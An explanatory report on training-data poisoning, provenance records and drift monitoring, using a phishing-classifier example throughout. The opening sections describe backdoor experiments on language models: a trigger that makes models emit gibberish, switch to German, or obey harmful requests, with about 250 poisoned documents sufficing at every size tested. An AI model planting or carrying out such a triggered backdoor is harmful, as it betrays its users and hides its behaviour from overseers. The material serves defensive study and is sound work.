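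Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also did extra runs with half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

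The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Each document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this effect using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They tested each model on 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

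The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked on all four sizes with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model was the last to show the effect with 250 documents, and its perplexity ended about 240 higher, while the others reached increases of 400 or more. With 500 documents, the four curves largely overlapped.

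The team found the same pattern in experiments that needed less compute. They taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the training data. They also fine-tuned a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests when the requests ended with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

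These experiments cast doubt on advice from NSA and its partners, who had recommended adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison so that the model "forgets" it. Clean data mixed in with the poison hardly diluted its effect. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did weaken the German-switching backdoor, but slowly and unevenly.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that companies give a model before release, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant. Anthropic notes that previous work found it harder to make models write insecure code or ignore their safety rules. It adds that the trend might not hold above 13 billion parameters, and argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any particular document into the training set, rather than the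 number of documents.

Work on expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots suggests that attackers could get far more poisoned data into a training set than they need. Souly and colleagues note that if 6.5% of English Wikipedia were poisoned, the poisoned text would make up about 0.27% of DOLMA, a typical public dataset for training language models. That is nearly 1,700 times the share that was enough to compromise the 13-billion-parameter model in their study.

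Even a small share of untraced data can matter to an assessor. If somebody planted 250 bad rows among the phishing classifier's 2 million, a random sample of 300 rows would have less than a 4% chance of including even one. Nobody has shown that 250 rows would be enough to poison a phishing classifier, which learns a different task and trains on far less data. But even if 99% of the rows had a known source, the other 20,000 could include far more than 250 bad ones.

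### Looking for attacks in the past

Split-view poisoning had been possible for years before anyone described it, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already tried it. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original files for CC3M, so their search gave a clear answer. One domain with more than ten images fitted the pattern they were looking for. A speculator had bought it, and every request for an image returned an advertisement. This was not an attack, but a model trained on the list would have learned to match the old captions to the advertisement. Comparing exact hashes turned up two more candidates, but in both cases the owner had let the registration lapse and then renewed it, and the images had only been re-encoded.

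LAION-400M was much harder to check for tampering because nobody had kept the original image files. The researchers had only embeddings, numerical summaries that an image model had produced when the list came out. They compared these with embeddings of images they downloaded later. By August 2022, some 183 million images appeared to have changed, across 4.2 million of the list's 5.6 million domains. The researchers could inspect only a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is decent evidence against a large, crude attack, but a careful attacker might have changed an image without changing its embedding much. Stored hashes would have revealed such a change.

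Untraceable data causes problems even without an attack. Carlini and colleagues cite work by Abeba Birhane and others, who found pornography, racist slurs and other extreme material in LAION-400M. The dataset's makers had gathered it from the open web with little checking, which probably explains the material. Anyone removing it needs to know where the images came from and which later datasets copied them. There can be many such copies, because developers often publish subsets of large datasets under new names.

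### Working back from a wrong answer

The first evidence of a successful attack may be a single bad output, such as a fraudulent message that gets through the phishing classifier with a suspiciously low score. Engineers then want to know which training rows caused the low score. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) proposed the first method for tracing this in deep neural networks.

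Checking rows one at a time doesn't work, since a poisoned row usually has little effect without the others. An older technique that estimates the influence of each row achieved less than 69% precision and recall on a small image dataset. On a large one it was still running after 15 days. Shan and colleagues instead remove innocent rows in large groups until only the guilty ones remain:

1. They estimate how each row affects the model's parameters and use this to sort the rows into two clusters. Poisoned rows tend to end up together, because they pull the model in a similar direction.
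2. They make a copy of the model forget one cluster. Retraining without it would take too long, so they fine-tune the copy to give every answer equal probability on those rows while keeping its answers on the rest.
3. They give both models the input that caused the wrong answer. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original, the forgotten rows were probably not to blame, and the method sets them aside.
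4. They repeat the process with the rows that are left, and stop when they can't remove any more.

The test in the third step compares losses. A low loss means that the model is confident in the answer. With *F* for the original model, *F*⁻ for the copy, and (*x*, *y*) for the input and the wrong answer, a cluster counts as innocent if

ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*) ≥ ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*)

In the dirty-label attacks, where the attacker also controls the labels, the process needed at most four rounds. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the rows it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned rows (recall). A run took between two minutes and three and a half hours. On the malware classifier, which is the most similar to a phishing filter, precision was 99.2% and recall was 98.2%. At those rates, if the fraudster had planted 1,000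 rows, the method would find about 982 of them and wrongly flag about eight clean ones.

The poisoned rows that the method misses may not matter much. For the dirty-label attack on which its recall was lowest, Shan and colleagues removed only the poisoned rows it had missed and ran the attack again. The attack's success rate fell by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 when they removed the same number of poisoned rows at random. Attackers who tried to defeat the method lowered its precision and recall by less than 4%.

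Those results come from favourable conditions, though. In the dirty-label experiments, the attackers had poisoned 10% of the training data by default, nearly 3,000 times the share that sufficed for the smallest language model and over 60,000 times the share for the largest. Later researchers have also found weaknesses. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send only model updates to a central server. Their server saves some of these updates during training and, after an attack, identifies the participants who sent the harmful ones. In the 2024 version, they note that the method of Shan and colleagues, and another called GAS, did less well on ordinary centralised training when the data was unbalanced. A mail provider's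 data may well be unbalanced, because one kind of report can greatly outnumber the rest.

Traceback also requires the model, its training procedure and the exact training data, so a provider that overwrites its training file every week no longer has the data to search. The method returns only a set of rows, so Shan and colleagues rely on provenance logs to identify the supplier who sent them or the server where somebody inserted them.

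### Recalling a bad feed

The mail provider can start more easily if the security company that supplies its URL feed discloses the breach. Suppose the company announces on the Monday of week 20 that an intruder controlled the feed for nine days, from the last day of week 10 to the first day of week 12. The intruder deleted his own gang's addresses and added the login pages of several real banks. The provider trains a new model at the end of each week on all the data it has collected so far, so model 19 is in service when the announcement comes.

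The feed supplies 12,000 rows a week, or about 15,400 in nine days. If the labelling script also marks a user report as phishing whenever it contains an address in that week's feed, some user reports will have the wrong label too, including genuine bank messages and messages from the gang. The provider then has to remove the bad rows and relabel the user reports in batches 10, 11 and 12 with a corrected feed.

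| Task | With a full lineage record | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bad rows | Look up the feed's rows by arrival time: about 15,400 | Impossible after the merge, since the rows look alike |
| Decide which batches go | None entirely; relabel batches 10 to 12 | Batches 10 to 12 (123,000 rows) if the weekly files survive; batches 10 to 19 (410,000 rows) if only an older backup does |
| Identify affected phishing models | Models 10 to 19 | Every model since week 10, if anyone knows when each was trained |
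| Retrain | The current model, once, and any other model in use that the record leads to | The current model, and whichever others somebody remembers |

With the record, engineers can also keep rows that they would otherwise lose. Where the list of merged identifiers shows that users reported the same message, engineers drop only the feed's copy. If the provider holds back some rows each week to test its models, the record will also show which of those came from the feed. This matters because a model trained on bad data can score well on a test that contains the same errors.

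While engineers rebuild, they can go back to model 9, the last one from before the intrusion. Its training data lacks ten weeks of new fraud, so the provider would not want to use it for long. Models 10 to 18 are no longer in use, and engineers only have to mark them so that nobody restores one in an emergency.

The work grows if each week's training starts from the previous week's model. Deleting rows from the table then isn't enough, because model 19 was built on earlier models that were trained on those rows. Engineers have to return to model 9 and repeat all ten weekly runs, or train a new model from scratch. The work also grows if another team used model 11 to label data for a spam filter. The filter was never trained on the feed itself, and without a record of where its labels came from, it would probably stay in service.

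### Does a record help if it doesn't stop the attack?

Even with perfect documentation of the tampered feed, the provider could still have trained ten models on it. Documentation also would not keep a well-timed Wikipedia edit out of the training data. It can prevent split-view poisoning, however, because a recorded hash keeps the attacker's image out of the dataset if somebody checks the hash at download.

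The usual argument for lineage records is that they shorten an attack and make the damage easier to repair. The second point is the stronger one. In the example, the provider removes 15,400 rows and reruns a script, but without the records it might have thrown out 410,000 rows and still missed the spam filter. Records also help when a warning turns out not to apply, because a company that can show within an hour that none of its models used the affected data does not need to retrain anything.

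A lineage record saves the most time where data stays in use for years, where new models build on earlier ones, and where several teams share the same sources. If the provider instead trained from scratch each week on only the last eight weeks of data, batch 12 would drop out by itself at the end of week 20, and a lineage record would save a few days at most.

Complete data records can shorten an incident only after someone discovers it. A backdoor can stay hidden until someone types the trigger, which ordinary tests don't include. Shan and colleagues argue that good forensics would also deter attackers, who risk being identified. That might deter a data vendor who could lose a contract, but it won't deter a fraudster with a hundred throwaway email accounts. In the feed example, the intruder had about nine weeks between his first change and the supplier's warning, and complete records would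 not have shortened that period.

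## How drift is detected

The tampered feed went unnoticed for nine weeks, and a drift monitor might have exposed it sooner. The intruder had added real banks' login pages, so model 11 probably quarantined more genuine bank mail once it was in service. A monitor that tracked quarantine rates for each type of sender could have raised an alarm within days, but one that tracked only the wording of incoming mail would not have, because the mail had not changed.

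### What can change

Let *X* be a message as the classifier receives it, in the form of numbers, and *Y* its correct label, phishing or legitimate. P(*X*) describes how often each kind of message arrives, P(*Y*) is the share of all mail that is phishing, and P(*Y*|*X*) is the chance that a message of a given kind is phishing. Researchers name drift after the part that changes:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(*X*) while P(*Y*|*X*) stays the same. A new corporate customer joins, and its accounts department receives thousands of invoices a day. An invoice with a given wording is as likely to be fraudulent as before, but the classifier now has to judge many more of them.
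- Label shift is a change in P(*Y*) while P(*X*|*Y*), the make-up of phishing mail and of legitimate mail, stays the same. A gang doubles its output without altering its messages.
- Concept drift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), as in the earlier example of the merger and the new login page.

The names vary. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, call a change in P(*X*) alone "virtual drift" and a change in P(*Y*|*X*) "real" drift. They also point out that the categories overlap, because Bayes' theorem links the quantities:

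P(*Y*|*X*) = P(*X*|*Y*) P(*Y*) / P(*X*)

Suppose 20% of phishing messages and 1% of legitimate ones ask the reader to open an invoice online. If 5% of all mail is phishing, a message with this request has a 51% chance of being phishing. If a gang sends more phishing and raises its share to 10% of mail, the chance becomes 69%. The messages look the same as before, but the right decision about a borderline one may have changed.

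A monitor that receives only inputs can't detect concept drift if P(*X*) stays the same. Suppose 1,000 messages a week ask users to log in at an unfamiliar address, and 950 of them are phishing. After the merger there are still 1,000, but only 400 are phishing. The monitor computes the same counts, averages and distributions from the messages as before. Adding the classifier's scores doesn't help, because a fixed model gives the same messages the same scores. In practice the merger would probably also raise the number of such messages for a while, and an input monitor might catch that.

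The speed of the change also affects detection. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) call drift abrupt if the distribution changes at once, gradual if old and new kinds of data mix during a transition, and incremental if one kind turns continuously into another. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of 15 detectors, also covers recurring drift. Tax-refund scams that return every spring would be an example.

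### Comparing old data with new

NSA and its partners advise operators to compare the distribution of the training data with that of later data, and say that how often to check depends on the application. Engineers can make this comparison in several ways.

The population stability index (PSI) is the simplest. An engineer divides the values in the reference window into bins, then computes what share of the live data falls into each one. With *p*ᵢ for the reference share of bin *i* and *q*ᵢ for the live share,

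PSI = Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Here is the calculation for the classifier's phishing scores in three bins:

| Score | Reference | Live | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Many teams treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. By that standard, a PSI of 0.063 counts as stable, even though the number of high-scoring messages has risen by half. The two thresholds are conventions and were not derived from the harm that a change of a given size does to a phishing classifier.

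The thresholds also don't adjust for sample size. When nothing has changed, the expected PSI is roughly (*B* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*) for *B* bins and windows of *n* and *m* messages. With ten bins and 100 messages in each window, it is 0.18, so chance alone will usually push PSI above 0.1. With 50,000 messages in each window, it is about 0.0004. An empty bin makes the logarithm undefined, so engineers have to merge bins or add a small number to each share. PSI also doesn't show the direction of a change. It would again be 0.063 if high scores had fallen from 30% to 20%, which could be much worse for a phishing filter.

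The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on a single numeric quantity and needs no bins. If *F*ₚ(*z*) is the share of reference values at or below *z*, and *F*_q(*z*) the same share for live values, the test uses the largest gap between them:

*Z* = sup |*F*ₚ(*z*) − *F*_q(*z*)|, over all values *z*

In the PSI example, the low bin holds 50% of reference scores and 40% of live ones, and the low and middle bins together hold 80% and 70%, so the gap is 0.10 at both boundaries between bins. With 100 messages in each window, chance produces a gap of about 0.19 or more one time in 20, so a gap of 0.10 is weak evidence of drift. With 50,000 in each, chance produces a gap of 0.01 or more less than one time in 20. A busy mail provider will therefore get statistically significant results from changes far too small to matter.

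The KS test can also miss a change in the relationship between quantities. For example, the share of mail with attachments and the share from new senders might both stay the same while attachments start to come mainly from new senders.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs, so it can detect changes of this kind. It needs a kernel *k*, a function that gives 1 for two identical messages and close to 0 for two very different ones. The estimate averages the kernel over pairs of messages:

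MMD² = mean *k*(old, old′) + mean *k*(new, new′) − 2 × mean *k*(old, new)

If old and new messages come from the same distribution, a new message resembles an old one as much as old ones resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) used the kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between points. To test whether a result is significant, software shuffles the messages between the two windows many times and checks how often the shuffled data gives a value at least as large.

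The computation MMD requires grows with the square of the sample size. Two windows of 50,000 messages contain about five billion pairs, and each shuffle in the permutation test requires another pass over them. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 new samples for this reason. MMD also loses statistical power as the number of dimensions rises, so engineers often have to compress the inputs first.

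A provider can also detect drift by training a classifier to tell old data from new. The provider mixes equal numbers of old and new messages, trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the number of correct answers among *N* test messages follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. With 400 test messages, the classifier would then get about 200 right by chance, and 230 or more only about once in 600 tries.

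This method also yields examples, because engineers can read the messages the classifier most confidently labels as new. But it needs a fair amount of training data, and the classifier can rely on an irrelevant feature to distinguish old messages from new ones. If somebody leaves the date in the header, the classifier will separate March from April perfectly using the date alone, which has nothing to do with fraud.

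### Following a stream

These tests compare two windows that somebody has chosen. ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, adjusts its own window. It keeps a run of recent values between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer, and tries many ways of splitting the run into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than ε, it signals drift and drops the older part. In its basic form,

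ε = √[ ln(4*n*/δ) / 2*m* ], where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

Here *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the parts, *n* is their sum, and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With δ = 0.002 and 1,000 messages in each part, the error rate has to move by about 12 percentage points before ADWIN signals a change, compared with 4 points for 10,000 messages in each part. Practical versions use a tighter limit when the values vary little, but a small change still takes a lot of data to confirm.

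CUSUM, an older method, adds up small deviations. For each new value *x*ₜ it computes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *a*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ passes a limit. Here μ is the normal average and *a* an allowance for harmless variation. A lasting rise smaller than *a* may never trigger it. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate and raises an alarm when the rate climbs well above its lowest level so far.

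ADWIN and CUSUM can monitor any series of numbers, so an operator without labels can run them on the classifier's scores. DDM needs labels because it tracks which answers were wrong. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) compared these methods without labels, and had to generate artificial ones for DDM and for STEPD, another method that tests for changes in accuracy.

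### Estimating accuracy without labels

Operators care more about whether the model is making more mistakes than about whether the data has changed. A rough estimate is possible if the model is calibrated, which means that among messages it scores at 0.9, about 90% really are phishing. If the provider quarantines everything above 0.5, the expected accuracy over *n* messages with scores *s*ᵢ is

*A* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ max(*s*ᵢ, 1 − *s*ᵢ)

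Three messages with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 give an average confidence of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3, or about 77%, because a score of 0.2 means 0.8 confidence in the other class. If the average over all mail falls from 97% to 91%, the model is receiving more messages that are hard for it to classify, and someone should look at them.

The estimate fails under concept drift because the classifier's scores were calibrated on the old relation between messages and labels. In the merger example, the classifier still gives the login requests scores near 0.95, and the estimated accuracy on them stays at 95%, but the true accuracy has dropped to 40%.

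More elaborate methods infer problems from disagreement between models. STUDD, one of the detectors Cerqueira and colleagues tested, trains a second model to imitate the first and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, which also uses disagreement and aims to ignore harmless changes. Its statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and its detection rate varied between runs, so it needs careful tuning. No such method can fully avoid the merger problem, because anything software computes from identical messages and scores will also be identical.

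A small number of labels can still help show whether a shift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new, then obtained correct labels for only the inputs it was most sure were new. The deployed model's accuracy on those inputs gave a good indication of harm. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the samples. The mail provider could ask an analyst to read 50 messages instead of 50,000.

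### Late labels and too many alarms

Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, that correct labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so operators treat changes in inputs and predictions as a substitute for measured performance. For example, some users report a phishing message within minutes, and others only after the bank calls, if at all. Weekly retraining makes the delay more of a problem, because if labels take ten days to arrive, they show the error rate of a model that the provider has already replaced.

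Analysts can label a random sample every day, but small samples are noisy. Suppose they check 200 messages a day and the classifier normally gets 2% wrong, or about four. Eight errors in one day could mean the error rate has doubled, but chance alone produces eight or more on about one day in 20. Over a week, they would expect 28 errors at the normal rate and 56 at double that rate, a fairly clear difference.

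Monitors that need no labels can run all day, but they tend to produce too many alarms. If the provider tests 200 features every day at the 1% significance level, it will get about two false alarms a day when nothing has changed, or some 730 a year, and engineers would soon stop reading them. If the features are independent, at least one false alarm will go off on 87% of days.

The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 features, the threshold for each test would be 0.005% instead of 1%, and the provider would get a false alarm on no more than about one day in 100. But a real change would have to be larger, or last longer, before any test detected it.

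The correction also doesn't prevent alarms about real but harmless changes. Sunday's mail differs from Friday's, so a monitor that uses Friday as its reference window will raise an alarm every Sunday. Comparing each Sunday with earlier Sundays solves that problem. A reference window that moves forward with time stops a permanent harmless change from setting off alarms forever, but it also hides slow harmful changes, including any that an attacker introduces gradually.

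*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a model that predicts which customers of a website will leave. A sudden drop in page visits by younger users triggers a drift alert. A marketing campaign may have temporarily drawn in older shoppers, in which case engineers should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case they should retrain the model. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the records, in which case retraining would make things worse. The drift statistic is the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, engineers need error logs, a calendar of campaigns and knowledge of where the data came from, which is a practical reason to keep lineage records with the drift monitor.

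Leest and colleagues found that many teams use such knowledge, but haphazardly. An engineer might write a rule that raises an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, but explain the reason only in a chat message.

Averages over all mail can also hide a serious local failure. If the merged company receives 1% of the provider's mail and its error rate rises from 1% to 31%, the overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.3%. A separate monitor for each customer would show the problem, but testing 200 features for each of 500 customers would require 100,000 tests a day. The provider would do better to monitor a few quantities for each customer, such as the quarantine rate and the share of messages that users release.

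### Testing a monitor on a known shift

Operators rarely know when real drift began, so they can't use live data to find out what a monitor has missed. Instead, they can test the monitor on drift they introduce themselves. The mail provider could take two weeks of archived mail with no apparent drift, pick a random hour, and replace the links in a tenth of the phishing messages after that point with QR codes. It would run the monitor on the altered archive, then repeat the test with other starting times and changes. It would also run the monitor on unaltered mail to count false alarms.

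Iovine and colleagues set a maximum delay after the drift begins. The first alarm within that period counts as a detection and any further ones as repeats, and an alarm at any other time is false. They combine the results in one score:

*M*₁ = TDR × (1 − FAR) × (1 − average delay / maximum delay)

TDR is the share of drifts that the monitor detected. FAR is the share of its alarms that were false, excluding repeats. If the provider injects ten shifts and allows five days to detect each, a monitor that detects eight after one day on average, with two false alarms, scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. One that detects all ten immediately, with ten false alarms, scores 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.50. The scores are nearly equal, but the engineers on call would notice a big difference, so the provider should check detection rate, delay and false alarms separately.

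### What the comparisons found

Rabanser and colleagues made the classic comparison of tests that need no labels, using two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed part of one class, and altered 10%, 50% or all of the data. They then gave each method between 10 and 10,000 of the new images and tested at the 5% level, with five random splits of the data. The table shows the share of simulated shifts that four of the methods detected:

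| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the deployed classifier's scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best overall method used scores that the deployed classifier already produces, so it takes very little work to add. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. For a label shift created by removing part of one class, it detected 7% of cases with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

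The tests also found a shift that nobody had deliberately introduced. The sixes in MNIST's own training and test sets differ slightly in shape (*p* = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), although most people had treated the two sets as random samples of the same data. The difference did not harm the classifier, so a provider that retrained after every significant result would have done so unnecessarily.

More recent benchmarks test detectors on streams, where timing matters. Cerqueira and colleagues took seven real datasets, including electricity prices and gas-sensor readings, and shuffled each one to remove any drift it already contained. They then injected one of four changes at a random point and repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. They ranked 14 detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of drifts detected. These are average ranks for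 abrupt drift, where 1 is best and 14 worst:

| Detector | What it monitors | Drop high values of one feature | Reorder the features | Drop part of one class | Relabel one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 4.1 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| STUDD | Imitation of the model | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs only | 12.7 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 13.1 |

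ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when the researchers reordered the features. It ranked close to last when they relabelled a class, because relabelling leaves the inputs unchanged. It also did badly when they dropped high values of a feature, which does change the inputs, so a monitor can be insensitive to some changes even in the data it receives.

SEED and STEPD look like good default choices, but the benchmark gave every detector the correct label immediately after each prediction. If the mail provider's labels arrive a week late, alarms from either detector will be at least a week late too. Shuffling the data also removed daily and weekly cycles, which cause many false alarms in practice. Finally, average ranks only compare the detectors with each other, so even the best-ranked one may not be reliable enough to use.

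Iovine and colleagues found that the ranking of drift detectors can depend on the model whose errors they monitor. They ran three detectors with three different classifiers on one artificial stream with gradual drift, and scored them on false alarms, detection delay and missed drifts. DDM ranked first with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier, and raised a false alarm about once every 238,000 examples. It ranked last with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from a stream, and raised a false alarm about once every 1,400 examples. CUSUM ranked first with the Hoeffding tree and with an adaptive version of it.

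They therefore proposed a standard classifier for benchmarks and used nine configurations of it to test ten detectors on 16 datasets. This makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but it won't show how a detector would behave on the provider's own classifier. The provider would have to test that itself, and perhaps test it again if retraining changes the model a lot.

In both benchmarks, gradual drift was harder to detect than abrupt drift. Cerqueira and colleagues found that tuning on other datasets improved most detectors, and they attributed much of STEPD's success to this tuning. Iovine and colleagues left every detector on its default settings, as many operators would.

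### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) reports a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools. To find out how people monitor AI systems in use, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools.

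Rao and colleagues list detecting drift and declining performance as a separate barrier. They report two main difficulties: practitioners lack good labelled data to check a live system against, and they have trouble setting the baseline and the threshold at which a deviation should trigger action. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how to monitor drift when each finding quickly leads to a change in the system. The second question applies to any provider that retrains weekly, because every new model also changes the scores that the monitor uses as its reference.

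This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not test any method. The passage on drift is short and rests on one paper and a few participants' questions. The organisers worked from notes, not recordings of the workshops. The wider complaint about missing standards has more support, since it came up repeatedly in both the workshops and the literature. Naveed and colleagues found that tools for monitoring drift and performance were more mature than those for responsible use, such as fairness. The two findings are compatible, because a company can have dozens of drift monitors to choose from and no accepted way to decide which one to trust.

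### When a vendor can change the model

Workshop participants also told Rao and colleagues that they had trouble adapting to rapid releases from vendors. This matters most for companies that use a language model as an online service. Suppose the mail provider sends doubtful messages to such a service to check for phishing. The vendor may replace the model or change its settings without any change to the provider's own code or data.

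The provider can detect changes in the service with fixed test prompts. It keeps, say, 500 messages whose correct labels it knows and sends them to the service every week with the same instructions. Because the inputs never change, a lasting change in the answers must come from the service. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the provider should first send the whole set several times in one day to see how much the answers vary.

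Suppose the service got 460 of the 500 right last week and 440 this week. Of the 40 verdicts that changed, 30 went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. If the variation were random, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in 1,000 tries. The model has therefore probably become worse at the task.

Fixed prompts can't reveal changes in the live mail, so the provider also needs statistics on the service's everyday output. It can track the share of messages that the service labels as phishing, the length of its answers, how often it refuses to answer, and how often its replies are in a format that the provider's software can't read. PSI or a KS test can be used to check these numbers for drift. If they shift while the answers to the test prompts stay the same, the mail has probably changed. The test set also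 needs new examples from time to time, because a model could still recognise last year's frauds but miss newer ones.

Version pinning reduces the problem. Some vendors let a customer request a specific dated version of a model instead of a general name that the vendor redirects to its latest release. The provider can run its 500 messages on both the old and new versions before switching. The weekly test is still worth running because pinning may not cover the vendor's content filters or other software around the model. Vendors also eventually retire old versions. A provider that runs a downloaded model on its own servers has more control, and can check whether the file has changed by comparing its hash with the one recorded at installation.

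## How drift becomes a security problem

When a drift monitor raises an alarm, the provider has to decide whether the security team or the engineers who look after the model's accuracy should handle it. Published advice conflicts on this. The NSA and its partner agencies treat drift as a data security risk, while Huang and colleagues classify it as a safety issue, along with model errors and malfunctions.

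The agencies treat drift as a security risk for practical reasons. They warn that small losses of accuracy can grow into large ones that are hard to correct, and they want operators to use the same monitoring to tell drift from poisoning. But drift fits poorly with the definition of data security they quote, which is protecting data from unauthorised discovery, access, use, modification or destruction. For example, a fraudster who learns to write better emails can cause drift without doing any of those things to the provider's data.

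Huang and colleagues ask whether an attacker with a given kind of access could carry out a given technique against the controls an assessor can observe. If nobody caused the drift, there is no attacker or technique to assess. They accept that safety and security may interact, and the difficult cases all involve such interactions. Attackers can change their methods until a detector no longer recognises them, or feed data into the retraining loop, and a harmless change upstream can disable a defence.

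### Detectors that age

Attackers try to evade malware, phishing and fraud detectors. *Trident* (2026) recounts earlier research that found malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners such as VirusTotal, read the results, and change the code until nothing detects it. This is partly why detectors become less accurate over time, even though the developers never tamper with the detectors or their training data.

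For years, researchers underestimated this decline because of how they tested. They usually shuffled all their samples, trained on nine tenths, tested on the rest, and repeated this ten times. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a random split puts some members of almost every family into the training data. But a deployed detector also has to classify programs from families that did not exist when engineers trained it.

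Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They retested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, and reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |
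| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that a test needs a realistic share of malware as well as the right order. Only about 10% of Android apps are malicious. A test set with far more malware than that has few good apps to flag by mistake, which makes a detector's precision look higher than it would be in use. For example, a detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of good apps has a precision of 82% when 10% of the apps are malicious and 99.7% when 90% are.

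Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a score for performance over time, the Area Under Time (AUT). With *f*(*x*ₖ) for the F1 score in period *k*, and *N* periods,

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*f*(*x*ₖ) + *f*(*x*ₖ₊₁)]/2, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1

Area under time (AUT) summarizes a classifier's performance over a period as a single number. For example, monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, a neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and DREBIN, an Android malware detector, had 0.58, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. A provider that retrains every week might therefore prefer DREBIN, while one that rarely retrains might prefer the neural network.

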